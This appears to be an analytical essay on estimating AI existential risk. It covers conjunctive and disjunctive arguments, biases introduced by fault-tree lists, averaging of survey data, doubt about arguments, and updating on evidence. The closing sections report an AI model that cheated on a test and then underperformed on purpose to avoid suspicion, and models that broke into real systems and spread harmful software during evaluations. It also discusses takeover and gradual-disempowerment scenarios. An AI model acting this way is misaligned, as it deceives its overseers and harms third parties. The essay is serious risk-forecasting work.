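*Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* contains Soares's criticisms of Carlsmith's report and Carlsmith's point-by-point replies. Soares suspected that Carlsmith's 5% came largely from how the argument was structured. Someone who wants to look reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability near 50%, so multiplying *n* steps' probabilities tends to give about 1 in 2ⁿ. Carlsmith's 5% is between the results for three steps (12.5%) and six steps (1.6%).

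Soares's quick estimates for the three-premise version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. For the six-premise version he got 69%. His answer was lower with more steps even though he was looking out for this effect.

Soares didn't think Carlsmith's list of ways to avoid catastrophe, with its 95% chance of survival, was much of a check. Survival needed only one of those ways to work, so the habit that pushes a six-step catastrophe towards 1 in 64 pushes survival towards 63 in 64. He thought a better check was to write a list of things that must *all* happen for humanity to survive, and gave an example:

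1. People have at least 20 years to prepare.
2. Alignment turns out to be pretty easy.
3. The research culture takes alignment seriously and is competent at it.

With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which Soares said were not his own, the chance of reaching 2070 alive is 22.5%.

On Carlsmith's figures, futures that complete the list for catastrophe have a probability of about 5%. Futures that complete the example list for survival have 22.5%. That leaves at least 72.5% for futures that complete neither list, such as one where alignment is hard and nobody has had 20 years to prepare, but AI systems still haven't done a trillion dollars of damage. Two people who agree on every number in both lists can still disagree about all of these futures. One who treats Carlsmith's premises as necessary for catastrophe must count them as survival, while one who treats the other list as necessary for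 survival must count them as ruin.

The estimate therefore depends heavily on the choice of default, meaning what happens if the list isn't completed. Carlsmith addressed this in his reply to Soares. He thought people would have some chance of surviving even with less than 20 years to prepare, and that a research community that wasn't very competent might still solve an easy version of the problem. If people survive in 40% of the futures that miss at least one requirement, the example's total rises from 22.5% to 22.5% + 0.775 × 40%, or 53.5%.

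Carlsmith also objected to treating the choice of list as arbitrary. He thinks arguments have a "true conjunctiveness" that a good list should bring out. For example, a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them is true only if several unlikely things happen. In his view, the basic argument for AI catastrophe also contains at least two or three separate claims: advanced AI has to arrive, aligning it has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it. Soares agreed that only some arguments are naturally conjunctive, but thought Carlsmith had used the wrong kind of list for survival.

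Lifland made a related complaint in his review of Carlsmith's report. Board-game players often aim for a position from which they are confident of winning, and Lifland thought people should look for similar positions with AI. Carlsmith's premises encourage readers to ask whether a particular system or group of systems will disempower humanity, but the harder task is to reach a state in which nobody will deploy such a system. If 20 developers each had an independent 3% chance of deploying one, there would be a 46% chance that at least one of them did. A reader who pictured a single careful company might estimate a much lower risk.

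Lifland's own estimates for the six premises multiplied to 30%, and he put the chance of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35–40%. So other routes added perhaps five to ten percentage points, and most of his disagreement with Carlsmith was about the premises.

Carlsmith replied that aiming for a near-perfect future would bring in too many other issues, including misuse, mediocre outcomes and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland partly agreed, but still wanted to know which states would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe. That is a good question, but the world could fail to reach a stable state and still avoid a catastrophe by a given date. For example, it has gone more than 80 years without a nuclear war, though it has never reached a state in which one is impossible.

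An author who relies on a default should explain what would bring it about. A garden doesn't turn into a swimming pool unless someone digs, so "no pool" is a sensible default for the man with the spade. A pessimist about AI can point to competition, which pushes companies to deploy systems before they understand them, and an optimist can point to customers, engineers and regulators who fix faults as they find them. Which default is right depends on how strong these pressures are, and listing them doesn't establish that.

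### The multiple-stage fallacy in reverse

Sceptics can accuse Soares of the same mistake he found in Carlsmith. In an online dialogue, the pessimist Doomimir warns the sceptic Simplicia that two dozen things might change between when AI is too weak to be dangerous and when it is too strong to correct. Even if people prepare for most of them, he says, some of their solutions will fail on the first critical try.

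Simplicia asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose the true chance that everything goes well is 90%. Someone who splits this into 24 conditions and gives each one 95% will get

0.95²⁴ = 29%

To bring the combined probability back to 90%, each condition needs a probability of 99.6%, which sounds absurdly confident. She adds that a sceptic could once have argued the same way that AI image generators were unlikely, because they would have to draw convincing hands and birds and choose pleasing colours. Those problems turned out not to be independent, and image generators now exist.

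Doomimir calls this a stupid question and doesn't answer it. A better reply is that image generators didn't have to work the first time. Early ones produced terrible pictures, but these failures killed no one, and engineers kept improving them. Simplicia's example shows that one method can solve many problems together, but it doesn't show that people can do this on the first try.

Her question is still a good one. If a single property, such as an AI's willingness to accept correction, would solve all 24 problems, then survival depends mostly on that property rather than on 24 separate conditions. If each problem needs its own solution, the list describes the task fairly. A developer's record may give some indication of which is true. Fixing three problems only after each one happened doesn't show that a team can prevent the fourth, but preventing all three gives people some reason for hope.

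Listing many routes to catastrophe and giving each one slightly too much probability can also make catastrophe look too likely. Someone who can think of a dozen routes might give each 5%, because 5% seems modest for something that could happen. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is then 46%. If each deserved only 0.5%, it would be 6%. People rarely show this calculation. More often they say that "the case for doom is disjunctive" and leave readers to imagine a large total. To judge the claim, a reader needs at least a rough probability for each route and some idea of how much the routes overlap.

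### How a list changes people's estimates

In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested how people respond to an incomplete list. They showed students a fault tree for a car that won't start, with branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, mischief and "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Other students saw trees with three branches missing, and should have moved the failures from those branches into "all other problems". Instead, they assigned most of those failures to the other branches still shown.

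| Who answered, and what was missing | "All other problems" on the full tree | On the shortened tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting, ignition and mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students; battery, fuel and engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics; starting, ignition and mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average and still adjusted their estimates by less than half as much as they should have. The last column assumes that people who saw the shortened tree would otherwise have agreed with those who saw the full one. It doesn't measure how often cars actually fail for each reason. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower probability that a car would fail to start at all.

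*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) concluded from a later experiment that people fail to adjust fully for missing causes mainly because they judge causes by how easily they come to mind. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about a subject made a smaller error, though they still didn't adjust fully. No expert has long experience of AI takeovers, so readers of a list of routes to one should expect to do no better than the mechanics.

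Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a branch more weight when they saw it as two separate branches. Other researchers found the same effect in an experiment on causes of death. People estimated that 18% of deaths in the United States were from cancer, 22% from heart attacks and 33% from other natural causes, a total of 73%. A different group estimated the chance of death from any natural cause at only 58%. Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler built a general theory from results like these in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people judge descriptions of events, and describing a possibility in separate parts usually makes it seem more likely. Describing the alternative in separate parts makes the original possibility seem less likely.

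The longer list made people's estimates more accurate. Figures that Slovic and colleagues give for the 1970s imply that diseases caused about 92% of American deaths from disease, accidents, suicide and homicide. The 73% estimate was still much too low, but it was closer than 58%. Listing the parts had reminded people of causes they would otherwise have neglected.

These experiments show that a writer can raise or lower readers' estimates without giving them any new evidence. They don't show whether a long list of AI dangers makes people too worried or a short list makes them too calm. A fairer method is to break both catastrophe and survival into parts of about the same size. Catastrophe might be split into a sudden takeover, a gradual loss of control and everything else, and survival into successful alignment, successful containment, a halt to development and everything else. The reader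 gives each part a probability and checks that the probabilities add up to 100%. The two "everything else" parts need particular care because people tend to give them too little probability.

### Gradual disempowerment

People who think mainly about takeover can easily miss gradual disempowerment, a route in which people hand jobs and decisions to AI until they can't take them back. No AI has to hide its aims, escape its developers or fight anybody. This doesn't even require misalignment in the usual sense, since each system might do what its owner asks.

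The route therefore avoids many of the steps that critics find missing in takeover stories. Steckler doubts that hacking would lead to the military overthrow of governments, and Kaveh complains that nobody explains the killing, but neither objection applies to this route. Carlsmith's argument doesn't cover it, because his report concerns systems that seek power in unintended ways. That limit was reasonable, but anyone who quotes his result as the total risk from AI leaves this route out.

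The table uses Carlsmith's original credences to show how likely his route is to stop at each point. The last column, which is not his, covers whether gradual disempowerment could still happen if his route stopped there.

| By 2070, on Carlsmith's figures | Probability | Could people still be gradually disempowered? |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems aren't feasible | 35% | Probably not by then |
| They are feasible, but nobody has strong incentives to build them | 13% | Perhaps, if narrower tools take over most work |
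| Safe ones aren't much harder to build than dangerous, attractive ones | 31% | Yes, and trustworthy systems make it tempting to hand over decisions |
| Deployed systems cause no trillion-dollar failure | 7% | Yes |
| A failure happens, but people contain it | 8% | Less likely if the failure frightened them |
| Almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 5% | Already counted |

The 31% matters most here. These futures turn out well on Carlsmith's route because developers can build safe systems without too much trouble. People would also be most willing to hand over a hospital or a ministry to such systems. If a tenth of these futures ended in permanent gradual disempowerment, that would add about 3 percentage points, raising the total from 5% to 8%.

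Work that makes one route less likely can make another more likely. Suppose better alignment research halves Carlsmith's third credence, from 40% to 20%. The probability of takeover falls from about 5% to 2.6%, but the probability of a future with safe systems rises from 31% to 42%. If a tenth of those futures still end in gradual disempowerment, the probability of that route rises from 3.1% to 4.2%. The research is still well worth doing, but it halves the risk of takeover while reducing the combined risk by only about a fifth, from about 8.3% to 6.7%.

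These figures depend on the invented tenth, and gradual disempowerment also has a doubtful step. If AI systems still do as their owners ask, it isn't obvious why the owners couldn't take back the decisions they had handed over. The usual answer is that competition would stop them, since a company that returned to slower human managers would lose business to its rivals, and a country might fall behind its neighbours. But a law or treaty could bind all the competitors at once, so the route also needs governments to keep failing to agree on one until it's too late. If the owners keep control while everyone else loses it, the result is rule by a few people. That could be terrible, but it isn't humanity losing control to AI, so a forecaster should list it as a separate route.

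## Allowing for doubt about the numbers and the argument

Most of the probabilities in arguments about AI are guesses, and the people who make them usually say so, as Carlsmith did. After combining all the steps and routes into one number, a forecaster still has to decide how much to adjust it to allow for possible errors in the guesses or in the argument as a whole.

### Doubt about the probability of a step

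Suppose a forecaster thinks a step has either a 10% chance or a 90% chance of happening, and finds the two equally believable. In 200 cases like this, the chance would be 10% in about 100 and 90% in the other 100, so the step would happen in about 10 + 90 = 100 of the 200. For a single step, then, she should bet just as she would if she were sure the chance was 50%.

It can make a difference when she multiplies. Suppose the argument has two such steps.

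| Probabilities of the two steps | Product | How likely, if the doubts are independent | How likely, if they move together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 1% | 25% | 50% |
| 10% and 90%, in either order | 9% | 50% | 0% |
| 90% and 90% | 81% | 25% | 50% |
| **Mean product** | | **25%** | **41%** |

If the doubts are independent, the median product is 9%, far below the mean of 25%. Most of the possible products are small because one low probability makes the product low, even if the other is high. The one case in four where both steps are likely raises the mean.

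To see where the 41% comes from, call the two uncertain probabilities X and Y, and write E[X] for the mean of X. The covariance of X and Y measures how far they tend to be high or low together:

Cov(X, Y) = E[(X − E[X])(Y − E[Y])]

Multiplying out the brackets leaves E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], so

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

Here E[X]E[Y] is 50% × 50%, or 25%. If the doubts are independent, the covariance is zero and the mean product is 25%. If the doubts move together, X and Y are both 0.4 above their means or both 0.4 below, so the covariance is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the mean product is 41%. If one step is likely exactly when the other is unlikely, the covariance is −0.16 and the product is always 9%.

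Being unsure of the numbers doesn't in itself make the conclusion less likely. The conclusion's mean probability changes only if the doubts about different steps are related, as they often are in arguments about AI. For example, careless developers would make several steps more likely than expected.

A forecaster who conditions each step properly on the earlier ones has already allowed for this. If the first step happens, she should be 90% sure that she is in the 90% case. Her probability for the second step is then 82%, and 50% × 82% gives the same 41%.

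### Froolow's survey

Froolow (2022), in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argued that people worried about AI had overestimated the danger because they ignored this kind of doubt. Froolow, a health economist, wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker. The fund estimated a 15% chance of catastrophe if AGI was built, and gave 3% as an example of an estimate that would greatly change its plans.

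He surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. His questions followed Carlsmith's premises, except that they assumed AGI would exist and left out catastrophes that somebody deliberately told an AI to cause. When he averaged the answers to each question and multiplied the six averages, he got 18.7%.

He then used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied to the puzzle of why humans see no sign of aliens. For each of the six questions, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random, and it then multiplied the six answers together. It did this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or higher.

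Froolow's headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds of these products. To calculate it, one converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability. The arithmetic mean of the same 5,000 products is 9.65%, six times as high.

The geometric mean is so much lower because it is very sensitive to tiny values. Cutting one product from 1% to 0.01% barely changes the arithmetic mean but lowers the geometric mean about as much as cutting another from 50% to 1%. When a reader asked about extreme answers, Froolow removed the lowest tenth, and the estimate rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

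### Which average to bet on

Several readers objected that anyone deciding how to bet should use the arithmetic mean. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two bags a player draws from. One has 1 red ball in 100 and the other has 49 in 100. The player wins $80 for a red ball and loses $20 for any other. In 200 games he can expect to use each bag 100 times and draw red 1 + 49 = 50 times. He would then win $4,000, lose $3,000 and finish $1,000 ahead.

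The arithmetic mean of 1% and 49% is 25%, which correctly predicts 50 wins in 200 games. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. The game is worth playing only if the chance of winning is above 20%, so a player who relied on the geometric mean would turn down a good bet.

Froolow's own results lead to the same conclusion. He gives about a 5% chance that we live in a world where the risk is at least 50%. That possibility alone would contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk, so the total would be higher than 1.6%.

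Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds for combining different people's predictions of the same event, because it has done well on past questions. That record supports applying it to each respondent's own final probability, rather than to products assembled from the answers of six different people. In reply to a reader, Froolow also applied it to the respondents' own final probabilities.

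| The same survey, combined in different ways | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed between respondents | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Much of the gap between 9.65% and 17.3% is the covariance from the formula. Picking each answer from a random person makes the six answers independent, so the mean of the products has to be close to the product of the six means. That product is 9.74%, and nobody needed a simulation to find it. Keeping each person's answers together restores the links between them, and people who thought one step likely tended to think others likely as well. (Some respondents skipped questions, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable. The original 18.7% is also higher than 9.74% because Froolow averaged the answers to each question by their odds, which gives extra weight to answers very close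 to 100%.)

Froolow had warned in the essay that his method was "incredibly brittle" if the answers were correlated. After seeing the new figures, he still thought the effect was tolerable, because people's uncertainty about AI spans at least a factor of ten. That may be a fair defence of his general picture, in which most of the products are small, but it doesn't justify using 1.6% as the chance of catastrophe. Someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should use 17.3%, which is above the fund's original estimate.

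### Whether the spread matters

Froolow replied that the choice of average was a side issue, because any single number hides information people need. He gave the example of buying a house in an area where some houses have faulty wiring. A house wired by a bad electrician called Smith has a 50% chance of catching fire each year, and any other house has a 1% chance. If there is about an 18% chance that Smith wired the house, the overall risk is 10%.

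But no house on the street has a 10% risk. Each owner should first find out who did the wiring. The owner of a Smith house should then rewire it or sell it, while the owner of any other house can just buy ordinary insurance. Froolow therefore wanted funders to spend more on finding out whether the world is high-risk or low-risk, and to have a plan ready for each case.

This is good advice when the spread of probabilities corresponds to something people can find out. It is much less clear that Froolow's spread does. Suppose two respondents both say there is a 50% chance that alignment will fail. One thinks the outcome depends on luck, and that nothing anyone could learn beforehand would change the odds. The other thinks alignment is either very easy, with a 1% chance of failure, or very hard, with a 99% chance, and doesn't know which. The survey records the same answer for both, although only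 the second is unsure about something people could find out.

The spread in Froolow's results comes from disagreement among 42 people, so it doesn't establish that humanity probably lives in a low-risk world. To support that claim, he would need to identify what makes a world safe or dangerous and give a reason to think the safe version is more likely. He suggested looking at whether people could contain an AI that was trying to disempower them. The survey's self-described experts disagreed with everyone else most on that question.

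### Doubt about the argument itself

An argument can have sensible numbers in it and still be wrong, because it is missing a step or treats an optional step as necessary. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, it has really given the chance of disaster *if its argument is sound*. The full probability of a disaster X is

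P(X) = P(X given that the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(X given that it isn't) × P(not sound)

Suppose the report looks so solid that a reader puts the chance of a serious flaw at one in a thousand, and the chance of disaster if there is a flaw at one in a thousand too. The probability of disaster is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the disaster did happen, by far the most likely explanation would be a mistake in the report.

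Their main example comes from particle physics. Some people feared that an American collider, the RHIC, could create a form of matter that would convert the planet into more of itself. An influential analysis used about 30 steps to put the chance of this below two in a billion for each year of operation. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is more than a million times the risk the analysis was estimating.

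The safety case turned out to have a flaw. It relied on the fact that similar collisions happen constantly in nature and haven't destroyed the Earth, the Moon or the visible stars. But people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would see much the same thing even if such disasters were common and they had been lucky. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out five years after the collider started running. When they corrected for it, they got an even lower risk, under one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, which is why the formula needs a separate probability for the case where the argument fails.

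Ord and colleagues sort mistakes by whether they are in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was incomplete because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the Earth. The designers of a 1954 nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb was about two to four times as powerful as they had predicted. NASA lost a spacecraft near Mars in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another metric. In arguments about AI the calculation is usually short enough to check by hand, so most of the doubt should be about the theory and the model.

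The formula affects confident arguments on both sides. Take the ten-step forecast that gave transformative AGI a 0.4% chance by 2043. Suppose a reader in 2023 was 80% sure that the argument was sound, and thought the chance was 10% if it wasn't. That reader's probability should have been

0.8 × 0.4% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.3%

Now suppose someone has an argument that gives AI catastrophe a 95% chance, trusts it at 70%, and would otherwise say 10%. The result is

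0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 10% = 69.5%

That is still alarming, but it is far from near-certainty. Few arguments about unprecedented events deserve enough trust to support an overall credence of 95%. Even if a sound argument made catastrophe completely certain, and an unsound one left the probability at the same 10%, reaching 95% would require being at least 94% sure that the argument was sound.

The probability used when the argument fails, which we can call the fallback, matters more in one of these examples than in the other.

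| Fallback | Argument gives 0.4%, trusted at 80% | Argument gives 95%, trusted at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 67% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 70% |
| 50% | 10.3% | 82% |

Anyone relying on an argument for a very low probability therefore has to think hard about the fallback, because nearly all of the final answer can come from it. The best way to reduce its influence is to find another argument that could be sound even if the original isn't. Physicists did this when they addressed the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would make a black hole. They first argued that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If that was wrong, the black holes should keep their electric charge, and the Earth would have trapped natural ones long ago. If that was wrong too, either the black holes would grow too slowly to matter, or natural ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

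An AI company could strengthen a safety case in the same way. Suppose it has two arguments that each put the risk at 0.4%, each has an 80% chance of being sound, and their flaws are independent. Suppose also that the risk is 10% if neither argument is sound. The chance that both are flawed is 4%, so adding the second argument lowers the total risk from 2.3% to about 0.8%. The second argument adds much less if both rely on the same set of tests and the model could have recognised them as tests.

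### Where the fallback comes from

Choosing a fallback by trying to express complete ignorance can go badly wrong. *The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox*, an unfinished draft essay, gives an example. A journalist asks an imaginary cosmologist how likely it is that the universe is a simulation and that whoever runs it will switch it off. He says he has no idea. Pressed for numbers, he gives a 1% chance that the probability is between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10⁻⁹⁹, a 1% chance that it is between 10⁻⁹⁹ and 10⁻⁹⁸, and so on up to a 1% chance that it is between 10% and 100%. The journalist's article then runs under the headline that a renowned cosmologist predicts a 1 in 230 chance of shutdown.

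The journalist has done the sum correctly. The median of the cosmologist's range is 10⁻⁵⁰, but the mean is 0.43%, and about nine-tenths of that comes from the top slice. The essay treats this as a reason to distrust single-number estimates. A commenter gave a better diagnosis, which is that the cosmologist's starting range was wrong. For a range spread evenly over the powers of ten from some lowest value x up to 1, the mean is very nearly

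1 / ln(1/x)

With x at 10⁻¹⁰⁰, this gives 1 in 230. Setting x at 10⁻¹⁰ would have given 1 in 23, and nothing he knew about the universe favoured either choice of x. Spreading his belief evenly between 0% and 100% would have given 50%. All three look like ways of saying "I don't know", but they give very different answers, so a fallback has to rest on something the forecaster does know.

Carlsmith had two general doubts about his own argument. First, his picture felt like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future are generally wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered. Second, he and the people he talked to most about AI risk, who were also his friends and colleagues, were heavily selected for being worried about it. He had tried to allow roughly for both doubts in his credences, so a reader who lowers his 5% for the same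 reasons may be counting them twice.

The doubt about specific pictures of the future is a reason to trust the argument less, but it is little help in predicting what would happen instead, which could be a disaster nobody imagined. The same doubt applies equally to a detailed account of how companies and governments will keep AI safe.

The doubt about his circle suggests a bias in one direction, that he had heard too many of the arguments for worry and too few against. Selection can also bias surveys used to choose a fallback. When Bensinger surveyed people working on long-term AI risk in 2021, all 44 who answered gave a higher figure than Froolow's 1.6%, and the typical answer was between 20% and 40%. People who choose that work were probably worried already. People who choose to build AI for a living are also a selected group, though probably with a different bias.

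Thorstad objects that people make the problem worse when they give a sizeable probability to a bold, initially implausible claim without extensive argument. Much of his work criticises longtermism, the view that what matters most about many of our actions is their effect on the far future. Some defences of longtermism depend on the hypothesis that the risk of extinction is high now but will soon fall by a factor of thousands and stay low for perhaps a million years. When Thorstad says the evidence for this is poor, defenders sometimes reply that even a 1% chance that it's true would be enough, because so many future lives are at stake. He has the same complaint about claims that AI poses a large and reducible risk of extinction in the near term.

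His reason is that bold claims about the future are easy to invent. For example, someone could claim that a dictator named Carol will torture every living thing for a very long time. Thorstad would put the chance of one such story below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and nobody would think it sensible to assume 1% until he proved otherwise. Most detailed claims about the far future exclude one another, so most of them must have very low probabilities.

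The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, one of the people Thorstad was criticising, replied that he was making a point about how to weigh uncertain possibilities, not arguing for a particular number. He also thinks people can reasonably disagree about which claims are initially implausible, so Thorstad can't treat his own starting point as the default and expect only others to argue for theirs. And someone who declines to give any number will usually act as if it were zero, which is also a strong claim.

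*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) supports this last point with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned before the 1986 launch that it could end in disaster, though they had no large statistical trials to draw on. Decision-makers often have to work with rough and disputed probabilities based on expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice. But the *Challenger* engineers had seen damage to the rocket's seals on earlier flights. Thorstad could accept their warning and still ask what comparable evidence supports an argument about AI.

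The more a claim specifies, the lower its starting probability should be. The story about Carol describes one future among a vast number, while "people permanently lose control of AI by some route" covers a great many futures. A forecaster shouldn't give the broader claim a tiny probability merely because it is about something new, but shouldn't automatically give it 10% either. The reasons for choosing a fallback probability should still hold if the argument fails. They might include how often people have lost control of other powerful technologies or what today's AI systems do when they are tested. If two sensible choices of fallback give very different totals, the forecaster should report a range.

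Ord and colleagues make a related point about doubts that apply to everything. Such a doubt should affect what people do only if they have some reason to think it applies more to one choice than to the other. For example, no one can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. But with no plausible mechanism either way, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two worries cancel out.

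### Doubts about doubts

If a forecaster should doubt her argument, it seems that she should also doubt her estimate of how reliable it is, and then doubt that estimate too. The Scottish philosopher David Hume raised this worry in 1739. He argued that each new doubt takes away some of the confidence that was left, so that by the strict rules of reasoning nothing would remain of any belief in the end. (He thought people keep their beliefs anyway, because human nature doesn't let them follow the reasoning that far.)

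For example, someone might be 90% confident of a claim but only 90% sure that her reasoning is reliable, so she multiplies the two and gets 81%. She is only 90% sure of that judgement as well, which lowers her confidence to 73%. If the regress continues, her confidence is below 10% after 22 multiplications by 90%.

The usual answer is that these multiplications leave out half of the formula. They treat the claim as certainly false whenever the reasoning behind it is faulty. If that were right, she could do the same to the opposite claim, which starts at 10%, and reduce that to nothing too. But a claim and its opposite can't both have a probability near zero, because the two probabilities have to add up to 100%. When a doubt is justified, her credence should move towards the fallback, not towards zero. If her fallback is 50%, a 10% doubt about her reasoning takes her from 90% to

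0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%

Further doubts need not take her to 50% either. If she thinks her reasoning could as easily be 85% or 95% reliable, the mean is still 90%, so her credence in the claim stays at 86%. A doubt about an estimate changes the answer only if she has reason to think the estimate is too high or too low. Even if every new doubt did move her credence towards 50%, the total effect could be small. If she trusts her reasoning at 90%, trusts that judgement at 99%, trusts the next judgement at 99.9%, and so on forever, the product of these numbers is about 89%, and her credence ends up just below 86%.

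Ord and colleagues applied their formula to their own paper. In their example, a safety report's figure is one in a billion, and their method raises it to one in a million. If there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and the report's figure should be accepted, the combined estimate is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

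## Revising the estimate as steps are observed

A forecaster who combines the steps of an argument and allows for errors in it gets an estimate based on the evidence at the time. The forecaster should then revise that estimate as steps happen or fail. By late 2026 there was enough evidence on Carlsmith's premises to try such a revision.

### Deciding in advance what counts

In May the man with the spade tells his neighbours he'll dig a hole for his pool. By July the hole is two feet deep. He says the digging is going well, and a neighbour says it has stalled. They could have avoided the argument by agreeing in May that five feet by 1 July would count as passing the step and less than three feet as failing it.

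A forecaster can do the same by writing down, before the evidence arrives, what would count as passing or failing each step. She then uses the evidence to revise her credence in that step and reconsider all the later ones, because how a step happens can matter as much as whether it happens. For example, the final inspection of a pool is probably more likely to go smoothly if the council granted the permit in a day than if it granted it only after two appeals.

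A milder version of a step may be weak evidence for the step itself. If there is rock three feet down, a two-foot hole is little reason to think that the man can dig to five. The table lists suggested tests for Carlsmith's premises, each beside a milder event that wouldn't pass it. The last column uses his 2021 credences to give the chance that all six premises are true, once that premise and the earlier ones have passed. Before any have passed, the chance is 5.1%.

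| Premise | What would count as passing | What would not be enough | Chance of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | A system beats the best experts at something like scientific research or military strategy, makes plans, and understands how power over people would affect them | Record exam scores | 7.9% |
| 2. Strong incentives | Companies or governments pay heavily for such systems although narrower tools are on sale | Heavy spending on chatbots | 9.9% |
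| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | After years of well-funded work, developers still produce systems that pass their tests but would seek power in use | One model fails one test | 25% |
| 4. High-impact failures | Deployed systems that seek power in unintended ways do over $1 trillion of damage, in 2021 dollars | A break-in that costs its victims little | 38% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | Almost nobody has any real influence left, or any realistic way to regain it | People lose control of some computer networks for a month | 95% |

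The sixth premise has no test because it is mostly a judgement about how bad such a world would be.

A premise with Carlsmith's deadline of 2070 could be confirmed tomorrow, but it can hardly be disproved before 2070, so a forecaster who waits for a clear disproof will wait for decades. She also needs earlier checkpoints, such as a prediction of what she will see by the end of 2028 if the premise is false.

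### How much one incident is worth

The effect of an observation depends on how much more likely it was if the step is true than if it is false. The rule is

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the step is true) / P(evidence if the step is false)

Carlsmith originally gave his fourth premise a probability of 65%. At that probability, of 1,000 futures in which the first three premises hold, 650 contain a trillion-dollar failure and 350 don't. An observer might then see a small incident in which an AI system breaks into something but does little damage. If such incidents come first in 95% of the 650 futures with a failure, that is about 618 futures. If they also happen in 80% of the 350 without one, because accidents happen even when AI is handled well, that is another 280. The observer should then raise the estimate from 65% to 69%, because 618 of the 898 futures with a small incident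 also contain a trillion-dollar failure.

If small incidents happened in only 20% of the safer futures, the same observation would bring her estimate to 90%. People who disagree about what an incident means often disagree about how likely it would be in a safer future, but they seldom state that probability. It is best to write it down beforehand because it is easy to adjust afterwards.

### Capability and incentives

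Carlsmith's first premise looks close to being met. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, benefits when AI seems impressive, but he was arguing for slowing it down, and METR's estimate of the company's progress also shows a large acceleration.

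AI systems can also now work towards a goal for many hours. In security tests that Anthropic examined in September 2026, single copies of its Claude models worked for about 10 to 34 hours, trying one approach after another.

Strategic awareness is harder to observe. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a Claude model that obtained a test's answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was taking its overseers into account, which is part of what Carlsmith means by strategic awareness. But he also requires an understanding of what power over people would achieve, and cheating on a test doesn't demonstrate that.

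Carlsmith requires superiority only at *some* set of powerful tasks, so weakness at others doesn't make the premise false. A sceptic would do better to point out that systems of roughly this kind have been running for months without a disaster. This is slight evidence that the later steps are hard, because a few months is a short time and companies still restrict what these systems may do.

The second premise looks at least as strong. Carlsmith gave a 20% chance that people would prefer collections of narrow tools, but companies already sell general agents that write and run code with little supervision. New laws could weaken the incentives to build such agents. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would put outside evaluators inside AI companies and limit how fast AI may improve itself. With more than forty years left before the deadline, a reader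 could reasonably give each of these two premises a probability well over 90%.

### Misalignment

The evidence on the third premise is much more mixed. Anthropic's September assessment covered four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The test instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 real systems installed, while its written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation.

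Anthropic changed its interpretation of the incidents as it learned more. In July it disclosed three of them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and considered them closer to operational failures because the models seemed to think the internet was simulated. Researchers then reran the Mythos 5 incident from various points, adding stronger signs that the targets were real. The model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence became unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and was willing to risk harm to finish its task. It also said it should have been slower to infer the models' beliefs from what they wrote.

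A forecaster who dismissed the incidents in July as a mistake in the test setup would have had to reconsider them in September. METR is now investigating them independently, so the account may change again. When an update depends on one account of an event, the forecaster should record which one.

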